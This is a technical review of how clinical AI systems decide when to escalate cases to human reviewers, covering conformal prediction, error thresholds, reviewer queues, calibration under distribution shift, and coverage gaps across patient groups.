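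Suppose a review costs $10 and an error costs $333, the estimate from malpractice data in the previous section. The system should then accept an answer without review only if the chance of an error is at most 10/333, or 3%, so the answer must be at least 97% likely to be right. If an error costs $2,000, that threshold rises to 99.5%.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, derive the same rule from a points system. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding an answer earns nothing. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, so the system should answer when

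p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

In the dollar example, accepting a right answer saves the $10 cost of review. Accepting a wrong one costs $333 but also saves the $10, for a net loss of $323. So λ is 323/10, or 32.3, and the threshold is again 97%.

Song and colleagues tested the rule on language models that answer questions by querying a database of intensive-care records. GPT-4o alone answered 84% of the questions, and 54% of its answers were right. With λ = 1, the rule and a separate check for unanswerable questions reduced the share answered to 55% and raised accuracy to 69%. With λ = 9, the system withheld almost everything and scored 0.03 points per question, while GPT-4o without the checks scored −3.02. A system that refuses every question would also score 0.03, because about 3% of the questions had no answer in the database and refusing those earned a point. Since λ is above 30 in the dollar example,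 a hospital with a weak first-pass model may retain almost no cases under Chow's rule.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer gets a fraction h of such cases wrong, escalating costs c + hL, and the system should accept the answer when

1 − p ≤ c/L + h

In the dollar example, a 5% reviewer error rate lowers the threshold from 97% to 92%, and a 10% rate lowers it to 87%. The operator should measure this error rate, h, on escalated cases rather than ordinary ones.

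Chow's rule in this form treats all errors as equally bad. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, assign a penalty of 10 to a missed positive case and 1 to a false alarm. Suppose a perfect review carries a penalty of 0.5. For a patient with a probability q of disease, the average penalty is 10q for clearing the patient and 1 − q for calling the patient ill. The system should therefore clear patients below 5%, call those above 50% ill and escalate the rest. It should escalate a patient with an 8% probability of disease but not one at 60%, although the model is 92% sure of its answer for the first patient and much less sure for the second. An entropy gate, which escalates the cases closest to 50%, would wrongly prioritise the second patient for review.

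Singh and colleagues also calculate the review cost at which a gate breaks even, which equals the reduction in the cost of errors divided by the escalation rate. They tested gates on 15 datasets, three of them medical. In their table of averages, a gate that escalated 71.9% of cases reduced the cost per case from 0.340 to 0.021. The second figure is too low to include much review cost, so the gate breaks even at a review cost of (0.340 − 0.021) / 0.719 = 0.44, less than half the cost of a false alarm. However, the paper's text reports a saving even at a review cost of 0.5, which contradicts the table, so the break-even point is uncertain.

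### Limiting errors among retained cases

A hospital that cannot agree on a dollar value for a missed diagnosis may still agree that at most 5% of accepted answers should be wrong. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee this limit, because its α limits the error rate across all cases rather than among the accepted ones.

StratCP, a method that Jin, Moon and Zitnik described in a February 2026 preprint, directly controls errors among accepted cases. According to Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* page, it first selects patients whose prediction is reliable enough to act on, while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected. The other patients get prediction sets.

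The selection step builds on earlier work by Jin and Candès. Roughly, it uses the lowest confidence cut-off that keeps the estimated false discovery rate within a chosen limit. Suppose a hospital has 999 labelled calibration cases and 200 new patients, and sets the limit at 5%. At a cut-off of 0.90, the model is wrong on 14 of the calibration cases that score above the cut-off. The method adds one to both counts to be cautious, which gives 15 in 1,000, so the model should be both confident and wrong on about 3 of the 200 new patients. If 80 of the new patients score above 0.90, the estimated error rate among them is 3/80, or 3.75%. At a cut-off of 0.85, the estimate might be 6 wrong among 100 selected, or 6%, which is over the limit.

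Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cut-off calibrated on all patients would not suit them. StratCP calibrates their prediction sets only on past cases that the same selection rule would have deferred. With a 95% target, the sets contain the true diagnosis for at least 95% of deferred patients on average, which is more useful to a reviewer than the same guarantee across all patients. StratCP can also use clinical guidelines to favour sets of related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease, without losing this guarantee.

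Zitnik Lab reports tests with existing image models on eye and brain-tumour data, with a 5% limit on wrong selections. On a task with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected 119.2 patients on average, 4.8% of them wrongly, while accepting ordinary single-label sets selected 97.5, with 4.0% wrong. StratCP therefore selected about 22 more patients, with about two more errors. In identifying tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps determine the type of brain tumour, the ordinary method got 9.6% of its selections wrong, compared with 4.6% for StratCP. In selecting patients likely to survive at least 18 months, StratCP was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a rule that accepted the model's most probable answer.

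Selection could let doctors diagnose some brain tumours from an ordinary stained slide and skip molecular tests. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, estimates savings of about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case of glioblastoma, the most common aggressive type. These are projections, and the researchers list trials in clinics as future work.

The false discovery limit holds on average, so one batch of patients can exceed it. If the hospital ran the calculation for one patient at a time, the limit would instead apply to the chance that a patient is both selected and misdiagnosed, which is the weaker limit that ordinary conformal prediction already gives. StratCP as designed would therefore be easier to use in a screening service that reads images in daily batches than in an emergency department.

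### A limit that holds with high probability

Some hospitals will want more than good average performance, because they deploy a gate once and keep whatever threshold they happen to get. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, aim for a threshold that keeps the failure rate among retained cases below α with 90% probability. Their system is a router that chooses between a simple and an expensive model before either has run, but a gate could set its threshold the same way.

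For each possible threshold, they count the calibration cases it would retain and the failures among them. They then calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the failure rate at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing so few failures. A threshold passes if this bound is no higher than α. The paper gives these bounds, among others:

| Failures seen | 100 cases retained | 300 cases retained | 500 cases retained |
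|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Five failures in 100 retained cases is an observed rate of 5%, but the table shows that the true rate could plausibly be 9.1%. A hospital that wants to stay below 5% would need a stricter threshold or more cases.

The researchers tested the method on 35 datasets, none of them medical, in which the models predicted how accurate various neural networks would be. A case counted as a failure if the simple model's prediction was worse than the expensive model's by more than a set tolerance. With α = 0.10, the method found a usable threshold for 34 combinations of dataset and tolerance, and the failure rate on test data exceeded 10% in 7 of them (21%). With α = 0.20, the failure rate exceeded 20% in 8 of 66 combinations (12%).

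Uddin and colleagues attribute the poor result at α = 0.10 to thresholds that retained very few calibration cases, though chance in the test data may also have contributed. The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because a gate that retains nothing can't exceed the limit and so counts as a success. At α = 0.10, most combinations retained nothing. A hospital that has found a usable threshold can therefore face a risk above 10%.

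The search is also flawed. It starts with the most permissive threshold and, if that fails, tries stricter ones until one passes, so each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The paper justifies this with fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires the search to stop at the first failure. A hospital can fix this by starting at a strict threshold that retains a few hundred calibration cases, loosening it step by step, and keeping the last threshold before the first failure.

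The paper also gives a condition for whether any threshold can meet the limit. If the first-pass model is right on a share π of all cases, the gate must satisfy

share of right answers retained / share of wrong answers retained ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

In the 1,000-case table in the first section, the model is right on 90% of cases, and the gate retains 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That ratio of 2.7 is just enough to meet a limit of 4%. A limit of 2% would require a ratio of 5.4. If no threshold reaches that ratio, the hospital needs a better uncertainty signal or a better model, and recalibration won't help.

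### Matching the threshold to the staff

Many departments have a fixed number of reviewers, at least for the year. The operator can then rank cases by uncertainty and escalate the share that the staff can handle. If that share is 30%, the threshold is the uncertainty value that 30% of recent cases exceeded, which the operator can calculate without knowing those cases' diagnoses.

Filling the second stage's capacity with the least confident cases can work well if the confidence signal ranks errors well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test in which a small model got 7.3% of 1,218 questions about research articles wrong. Escalating the least confident 20% left an error rate of 2.6% among the rest, so the escalated questions contained about 64 of the 89 errors. But the proposed second stage, a larger model called Gemma 4 31B, was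 right on only 37 of the questions the small model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small model got right. The operator could therefore have filled the larger model's capacity every day and gained very little.

Waiting time also limits the share a hospital can escalate. Suppose 30 cases arrive each hour at random (a Poisson process), and the reviewers work as a single team that clears 10 an hour on average. If review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the average time from escalation to decision is

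1 / (10 − 30e) hours

where e is the escalation rate.

| Escalation rate | Escalated per hour | Average time to decision | Average number of cases in the queue or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 | 24 minutes | 3 |
| 30% | 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 32% | 9.6 | 2.5 hours | 24 |

Raising the share of cases escalated from 30% to 32% gives reviewers only 7% more work, but patients wait two and a half times as long. At one third, cases arrive as fast as the team can clear them, and the average delay grows without limit. These are long-run averages, so a clinic that clears its queue every evening would see delays shorter than 2.5 hours. Even so, a hospital should plan to escalate well under 33% of cases.

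The example also assumes, optimistically, that escalated cases take the usual six minutes. If they take seven minutes because they are harder, the team clears 8.6 cases an hour, and the average time at a 25% escalation rate rises from 24 minutes to 56. At 30%, the team could no longer keep up.

The spread of review times matters as well as their average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

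wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy, and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. At an escalation rate of 30%, ρ is 0.9. If every review takes exactly six minutes, v is 0 and the total time, including the review itself, is 33 minutes. If review times are exponentially distributed with the same average, v is 1 and the total is an hour. If a few cases take very long, for example because the reviewer has to call another hospital for records, v might be 3, and the total would be 114 minutes.

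Bartolucci and Vivo also model how reviewers should respond to a queue when checking one case delays all the others. The best response is to skip outputs whose risk of error is below some level, and that level rises as the queue grows. In one numerical example, it rises from 10.6% to 32.9% when risky outputs become more common. This result is theoretical, but a gate that escalates a fixed share of cases has a similar effect, because on a day with many difficult cases it retains some that it would have escalated on an easy day. An operator can prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on the uncertainty of a retained case and calling in more staff when too many cases exceed it.

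Reviewers can also clear cases faster than they can review them well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, recommends plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and capping the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. It also recommends occasionally adding known errors to the queue to check that reviewers still catch them. A radiology department that has kept records of reports that were later corrected could draw such a plot now.

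Chow's rule can show whether the staff is too small. Suppose the team can review the most uncertain 30% of cases, and the AI has a 90% chance of being right on the next most uncertain case. At $333 per error, a perfect review of that case would avoid about $33 of expected harm. If a review costs $10, the hospital would benefit from hiring more reviewers.

### A fixed α does not fix the workload

The target error rate alone doesn't determine the workload. Singh and colleagues used α = 0.10 throughout, but the average share of cases escalated ranged from 12.5% to 71.9%, depending on how they built the prediction sets. Using one cut-off for both classes escalated 12.5% of cases, while using a separate cut-off for each class escalated 38.3%. If 30 cases arrived each hour and the review team could clear 10, the first method would send the team about 4 cases an hour, and the second would send about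 11, more than it could handle.

The gate with the lighter workload was also less safe. It met its overall target mainly by covering the common label, and its sets contained the rare label, such as a disease or fraud, for only 30.5% of the cases that had it. The sets with separate cut-offs contained the rare label for 92.2% of those cases.

Zhao and colleagues chose α = 0.05 for ConfAgents using exam questions, so a hospital can't use that value to predict how many patients its clinicians would have to review. The hospital has to run the gate on its own recent cases and count the escalations.

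### What accuracy hides

Operators often choose a threshold from a curve that shows accuracy among retained cases at each escalation rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such a curve can be. They trained five networks to detect abnormalities such as polyps and inflammation in images of the digestive tract. The training images all had the same resolution, and the 5,909 test images had other resolutions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the networks' average prediction.

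Accuracy was 0.683 over all test images and 0.852 among the most confident 25%. Specificity among these confident images was 0.985, but sensitivity was only 0.611, so the networks called 39% of the abnormal ones normal. These figures imply that the networks correctly called most of the roughly 1,480 retained images normal but made about 219 errors, about 204 of which were missed abnormalities.

A test on familiar images would not have revealed the drop in performance. When the researchers mixed all the resolutions and randomly split the images into training and test sets, the most confident 25% contained no errors. The drop had more than one possible cause, because the networks in the resolution test also had only 837 images for training and validation. Whatever the cause, a hospital choosing a threshold should test on images from its own equipment and look at sensitivity separately.

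Accuracy can rise while patients become less safe. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a workflow on 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had already graded. The software cleared images it judged negative, and a specialist read the rest. This gate uses the probability of disease rather than uncertainty, but setting its threshold poses the same problem. The researchers judged each specialist against the grades on which the other two agreed.

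For diabetic eye disease, specialists had to read only 7.3% to 8.0% of the images. Average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%, but accuracy for one specialist rose from 99.22% to 99.31%. Among 6,767 images, 436 of which showed disease, the workflow missed about 15 more cases but raised about 21 fewer false alarms. Because so few eyes were diseased, the drop in false alarms outweighed the extra missed cases in the accuracy figure, although a missed case can lead to a patient losing their sight.

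The best threshold also differed between diseases. The software's original setting aimed to detect 99% of diseased images. Park and colleagues tried a stricter setting that aimed for 99.5%:

| Disease | Share read by a specialist | Sensitivity of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | From 7–8% to 8–9% | From 83–92% to 85–94% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | From 14–17% to 18–22% | Little gain |
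| Blocked retinal vein | Not reported | No change |

For diabetic eye disease, the stricter setting recovered most of the lost sensitivity with about one more reading per 100 images, but for macular degeneration it added several readings per 100 and achieved little. One threshold for all three diseases would therefore waste specialists' time on one disease or miss cases of another that could have been caught. A similar choice arose in the GEMINI breast-screening study, which simulated stricter and looser cut-offs.

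The workload figures are probably too low, because Park and colleagues excluded images on which the two reference specialists disagreed. For macular degeneration, the software would have referred 19.6% of all images, compared with 13.5% to 16.8% of those in the main analysis.

### How many calibration cases a gate needs

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. The hospital has only one, and its true coverage will be somewhat above or below the target. With n calibration cases, the standard deviation of the true coverage is approximately

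√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

At α = 0.10, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 1 point with 1,000. A hospital aiming for 90% coverage could easily get 85% or 95% with 100 cases, but would usually get between 88% and 92% with 1,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many cases.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a study of prostate biopsies, set aside 837 of 7,788 training biopsies for calibration. By the formula, that gives a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point at α = 0.10. But when each diagnosis has its own cut-off, the standard deviation for each depends on the number of calibration cases with that diagnosis. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a hospital would need about 10,000 randomly chosen cases to get 100 with the disease.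 It could instead collect cases of the disease separately.

A limit on retained-case error has its own minimum. Even if the gate makes no errors in calibration, the method of Uddin and colleagues needs at least

log(0.10) / log(1 − α)

retained cases to show that the error rate is below α with 90% confidence. That is 45 cases for a limit of 5% and 230 for a limit of 1%. If some of the retained answers are wrong, as is likely, the hospital needs several times as many. These are retained cases only, so a gate that retains half of all cases needs twice as many calibration cases in total.

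### Recalibrating on local cases

A large calibration set doesn't help if it comes from a different population. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* describes a model that sorts pancreatic cancers into two subtypes. On patients from another collection, four conformal methods with α = 0.05 covered only 78% to 85% of cases, even though two of them adjusted for differences between the groups or used a more elaborate calibration. The best of the four produced a one-label prediction set for every patient, so a singleton gate would have escalated nobody and been wrong on 14.7% of patients, about three times the 5% target.

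Thresholds set by software makers can fail in the same way. The retinal software was meant to miss 1% of diseased images. But for the specialist described above, it cleared about 15 of 436 diseased images that the specialist had caught, so it missed at least 3.4%.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues tested whether recalibration on local images could correct the probabilities. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. Using labels for 30% of the new images, they set the constant at about 3, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.172 to 0.039. The adjustment lowered a 99% prediction to about 82%. Under Chow's rule with a 97% threshold, the gate would have accepted that prediction before recalibration and escalated it afterwards.

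But temperature scaling does not change how the cases rank by uncertainty, so a gate that escalates the most uncertain 30% would pick the same cases as before and miss the same errors. The networks' AUROC for abnormalities also stayed at 0.72, so recalibration improved the calibration of the probabilities without making the networks better at finding disease.

Local recalibration also requires diagnoses for retained cases, which no clinician reviews. If a hospital recalibrated only on escalated cases, the calibration cases would be harder than those the gate assesses. The hospital can avoid this by sending a random sample of retained cases for review and weighting them more heavily, so that the calibration set reflects all patients.

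Such an audit takes reviewers' time. In the queue example, with 25% of cases escalated, reviewing a random 5% of the retained cases adds about 1.1 cases an hour and raises the average time to a decision from 24 minutes to 44, if audit cases wait in the same queue. With 30% escalated, the audit would bring in slightly more cases than the team can review. The hospital should account for the audit when it sets the threshold, or have reviewers do it in quiet hours.

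### What to report at each threshold

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines a basic set of measures for a gated system: the shares of cases retained and escalated, accuracy among retained cases, the number of errors among them, and the reduction in those errors compared with accepting every answer. In the 1,000-case example from the first section, escalating 25% of cases reduces accepted errors by 70%. The reduction means little without the escalation rate, because escalating a random 25% of cases would reduce accepted errors by about 25%, and escalating every case would eliminate them.

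Reporting the number of errors and cases alongside the percentage shows how precise the percentage is. With 30 errors in 750 cases, the error rate is 4% and its 95% confidence interval is 2.8% to 5.7%. With 3 errors in 75 cases, the rate is also 4%, but the interval is far wider.

A hospital also needs figures that this set leaves out. For each serious condition, it should know how many patients among the retained cases have it and how many of them the system missed, because the systems in the endoscopy and retinal studies both had reassuring accuracy figures but missed too many patients. It also needs the error rate after review, and the average and longest delays at the busiest hour, along with the workload at which they occurred. The same table should show the number of calibration cases, where they came from and when the hospital collected them, so that staff can tell when the threshold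 is out of date.

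## Errors that the gate does not catch

A gate escalates a case only when the first-pass model is uncertain. If the model is confident and wrong, the prediction set contains only a wrong diagnosis, and the gate accepts it. Suppose patient A from the abdominal-pain example, whose set contains only appendicitis, actually has an ectopic pregnancy. Her case never reaches the second stage, so improving that stage would not help her. As explained earlier, the conformal guarantee allows such errors. A stricter threshold helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

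### Missing and contradictory information

A model's probabilities depend on what the record contains. If nobody wrote down that patient A might be pregnant, appendicitis can look nearly certain. A larger model that reads the same record will probably make the same mistake, and so may a clinician who doesn't question the patient again. Agreement between the two stages is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right if both had the same information, and even unanimous panels are sometimes wrong. The second stage can correct an error caused by missing information by asking the patient or ordering a test, but only if the gate escalates the case.

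*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle incomplete and contradictory records. It used 40 healthcare scenarios, such as a refill request or a call to a nurse about chest pain. Each scenario had two wordings and five versions, which made 400 synthetic episodes. One version was complete. In the other four, an important fact was missing, an outdated summary followed newer information, sources conflicted, or a warning sign arrived after the request. The model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person.

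The researchers used 80 episodes for tuning and 320 for testing, and 100 of the test episodes required escalation. The prompt told the models to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information, and said that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The last column shows the effect of adding rules that read the record:

| Model | Correct action, complete record | Correct action, conflicting record | Escalations missed | Escalations missed with rules |
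|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% |

The models often identified the danger but responded with too mild an action. One request was for a thyroid medication refill, after which the patient reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma labeled these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but only asked for clarification. Overall, the prompt's warnings raised Gemma's missed escalations from 36% to 48%, because it more often asked questions instead of escalating.

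A gate based on the models' stated confidence would not have helped. Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong actions. Its AUROC for detecting wrong actions ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. When the researchers tuned a confidence threshold on the 80 episodes, the gate changed none of the models' actions.

The rules searched the text for phrases that signal a contradiction, a missing fact or a dangerous symptom. Combined with stated confidence, they cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, and escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't require escalation. The rules worked as well or better without stated confidence.

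The rules depended on exact wording. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased 30 phrases that the rules recognised, for example changing "shortness of breath" to "dyspnea", and the rules recognised none of the paraphrases. The rules also produced false alarms. For example, the pattern for a numb arm matched the letters "arm" and "numb" in "pharmacy, lot number". A language model that compares meanings recognised 90% of the paraphrased danger signs but only 30% of the paraphrases for missing information. The test contained no harmless phrases, so the model's false-alarm rate is unknown.

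The percentages are a poor guide to results in a hospital. One author decided the correct action for every episode, and no clinician checked the decisions. The 320 test episodes come from only 32 scenarios, and whoever wrote the rules knew the scenarios. All five models are small. When the researchers excluded episodes with more than one acceptable action, the rules no longer improved the largest model's overall score. The finding about confidence is more likely to hold in hospitals, because it matches the result of the hospital test in which a model's internal probability for pneumonia rose after researchers withheld the patients' histories.

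### Fixed rules for dangerous conditions

Larger models missed far fewer dangerous cases in Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark of 900 synthetic patients, 640 of whom have symptoms that make a dangerous condition plausible. For each patient, twenty models received a short intake summary, listed up to five diagnoses and could flag one as concerning. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the dangerous cases and GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, missed 2.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0% and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49.4%. Opus 5.5 and Luna also flagged about 28% of the harmless cases.

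These averages are low, but the failures are concentrated. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 2.0% of the dangerous cases, or about 13 patients, and 11 of them had pancreatic cancer. The test included only 25 patients with pancreatic cancer, so the model missed 44% of them. GPT-6 Astra also missed 11 of the 25. Outside the Llama family, no model missed a heart attack or a clot in the lung.

A hospital can add fixed rules that escalate a case regardless of the model's confidence. The benchmark uses such rules to label its cases. One covers patients who cough up blood and either are at least 40 years old or have a risk factor for tuberculosis. Another covers anyone who has black stools or vomits blood. In two rounds of blind review, reviewers agreed that all 25 cases selected by the first rule and all 32 selected by the second needed escalation. They agreed on 7 of 9 cases for a rule covering possible pregnancy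 with faintness or breathlessness, and Cortico Health Technologies dropped that rule.

The rules work on this benchmark because every symptom has a code. The paraphrase problem would affect them in free-text notes. They also can't catch a cancer that causes only vague symptoms. The benchmark doesn't show how much work the rules would create, because serious conditions are 4 to 16 times as common in its data as in primary care.

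Missed escalations are hard to measure. An earlier version of the benchmark gave each condition a single severity, so it labelled the case of a patient on a blood thinner with anaemia and black stools as harmless. In an audit of 150 cases, reviewers reached a decision on 142 and disagreed with the old label on 37. The old version had counted nine dangerous misses by GPT-5.6 Terra, and the reviewers agreed with only one.

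The new labels have weaknesses too. The reviewers were two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the benchmark, and clinicians have not finished their check. Cortico also left out cases that the summary could not settle. In the audit, the reviewers judged 27.0% of models' answers to these cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases Cortico kept. The published miss rates are therefore probably too low for complicated patients.

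### Diagnoses outside the list

The benchmark's patients can have only 49 conditions, and sepsis is not one of them. Similarly, if a gate's prediction sets draw on a fixed list, they can't include a condition that isn't on it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have such a condition. None of their 20 sets will include the correct diagnosis, and if half of the sets contain only one diagnosis, the gate accepts 10 wrong diagnoses.

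The coverage guarantee accounts for patients whose diagnosis is not among the model's labels only if the hospital keeps similar patients in the calibration set and gives them the worst possible score. This raises the cut-off, and the prediction sets for other patients grow to compensate. It is easier to drop these patients from the calibration set, but then the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

A detector for unfamiliar cases compares each new case with the training data and escalates those that look different. Lundström and Lindvall note that flagging every case outside a model's scope would solve much of the safety problem. Current detectors fall well short of that. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort skin lesions into four types and then showed it 362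 images of other conditions. They report that three detection scores based on the model's outputs had limited success in separating the new conditions from familiar ones.

Even a better detector would miss some cases, because an unlisted disease can look like a listed one. A record of an ectopic pregnancy may mention only nausea and pain low on the right side, much like many records of appendicitis.

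### New patients, scanners and seasons

The coverage guarantee also fails when the new patients differ from those in the calibration set. A change in how common each disease is can be enough. Suppose a gate with a 90% target covers 96% of patients with a viral infection and 76% of those with pneumonia. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, overall coverage is 90%. If that share rises to 60% in winter, coverage falls to 84%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

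*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* shows both kinds of change on images of lymph-node tissue. Coverage met its target on new images from the three hospitals that supplied the training data. It fell below the target on images from two other hospitals, and also when the researchers changed the proportions of healthy and cancerous tissue. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage there.

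Shakir and colleagues measured how such a change affects a gate. They trained and calibrated their skin-lesion model on images taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), then tested it on 1,376 smartphone photographs. The singleton gate used conformal sets with a 90% target. A second gate combined set size with three other signals, including the highest probability and entropy.

| | Dermatoscope images | Smartphone photographs |
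|---|---|---|
| Sets containing the true diagnosis | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Singletons | 51.0% | 26.4% |
| Errors among singletons | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| Cases retained by the combined gate | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Errors among cases it retained | 2.1% | 7.0% |

Coverage fell by 6 points, while the error rate among accepted answers more than tripled. The singleton gate would have accepted the model's answers in about 363 of the smartphone cases, and about 126 of those answers would have been wrong. The model also classified 43% of the melanomas as ordinary moles. Its highest probability predicted errors less well, with AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.70.

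The two image sets also differed in their mix of diagnoses. Ordinary moles made up 70% of the dermatoscope images but 18% of the photographs, while basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, made up 5% and 61%. When the researchers equalised the proportions of the four diagnoses in both sets, about three-quarters of the drop in the model's average F1 score remained. They also used a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, which in principle protects coverage against changes in how common each diagnosis is. The fall in coverage therefore suggests that the model scored lesions of the same type differently in the photographs.

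A hospital cannot directly detect a fall in coverage, because it doesn't know the true diagnoses of retained cases. Tracking the escalation rate would have revealed a problem here, because the share of singletons halved. But it would not have done so in the pancreatic-cancer study described in the previous section, where every patient from the new collection got a singleton.

Lundström and Lindvall describe the same weakness in monitoring a model's outputs. A change in the images, such as one caused by an update to a CT scanner's software, can reduce accuracy without changing the overall pattern of outputs. Monitoring the images themselves may catch such a change, but it also raises alarms about differences that don't affect the diagnosis. Planned changes are easier to handle because a hospital can switch the gate off when it installs a scanner update, send every case to the second stage,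 and recalibrate once it has enough diagnoses.

### Patient groups

Average coverage can hide much lower coverage in one group. In *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, conformal intervals met their 90% target almost exactly overall, but coverage was 20 to 30 percentage points below the target in the smallest of the groups likely to contain Black patients. The predicted doses were about as accurate for Black patients as for others, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

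Two studies of Alzheimer's disease disagree about which groups have low coverage. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) found low coverage for Black and Asian participants and for people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average shortfall of 6.1 points for groups at high clinical risk and no average shortfall for demographic groups. Coverage was still about 5 points low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points low for people with little schooling, but better results in other demographic groups offset these shortfalls in the average. The study also put all non-white participants into one group. Both studies forecast test results such as brain volume, so their findings may not apply directly to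 sets of diagnoses.

Gating can also widen differences in accuracy between groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest x-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then confidently report "no fluid" for patients who have fluid but no tube, even though these patients are the most likely to be untreated.

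As the threshold became stricter, accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On a task with photographs of celebrities, it fell steadily because the model assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers in that group than to its right ones. On a language task, when the model answered only half of the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

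Jones and colleagues found that when they trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any gating, a stricter threshold improved accuracy in every group. This training requires someone to identify the groups in advance and know which group each training patient belongs to, but few hospitals would think to record, for example, whether an x-ray shows a chest tube.

The usual remedy for unequal coverage is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, which *With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed as "equalized coverage". Like separate cut-offs for each diagnosis, this method needs enough calibration cases in every group. With only nine patients in a group, even using their worst score as the cut-off gives 90% coverage on average.

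Zhong, Wang and colleagues found that giving each group its own cut-off often worked worse than using a single cut-off when the groups were small. With a 95% target, coverage for people with two copies of APOE4 was 95.6% with the single cut-off and 57.8% with their own. The paper reports low coverage in 57 of 68 tests on high-risk groups. Its abstract attributes all 57 to the single cut-off, but the detailed results show that separate cut-offs caused many of them. Pooling more calibration data and never letting a group's cut-off fall below the general one brought coverage for the APOE4 group to 93.3%, but widened the intervals.

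Separate cut-offs can also make the sets much larger. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on records from a Boston hospital, with groups defined by race, sex and insurance. The gap in the table is the average distance between a group's coverage and the 90% target, in either direction.

| Cut-offs | Overall coverage | Labels per set | Gap (points) |
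|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 90.8% | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Separate for each characteristic | 94.5% | 1.26 | 8.0 |
| Separate for each combination | 96.5% | 2.80 | 19.7 |
| Learned from similar patients | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.8 |

The last method learns which patients tend to have similar nonconformity scores, converts each score to a percentile among similar patients, and calibrates the percentiles. None of these steps uses race, sex or insurance. The method gave small sets and a small gap, but the researchers did not measure errors among singletons, so its value for a gate is unknown.

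Equalising coverage between groups leaves problems even when it succeeds. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports that separate cut-offs raised coverage for Black college graduates from 86.7% to 92.5%, but widened the overall spread because coverage also rose in groups where it was already too high. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) shows that coverage can be equal for women and men but still differ widely between occupations within each sex.

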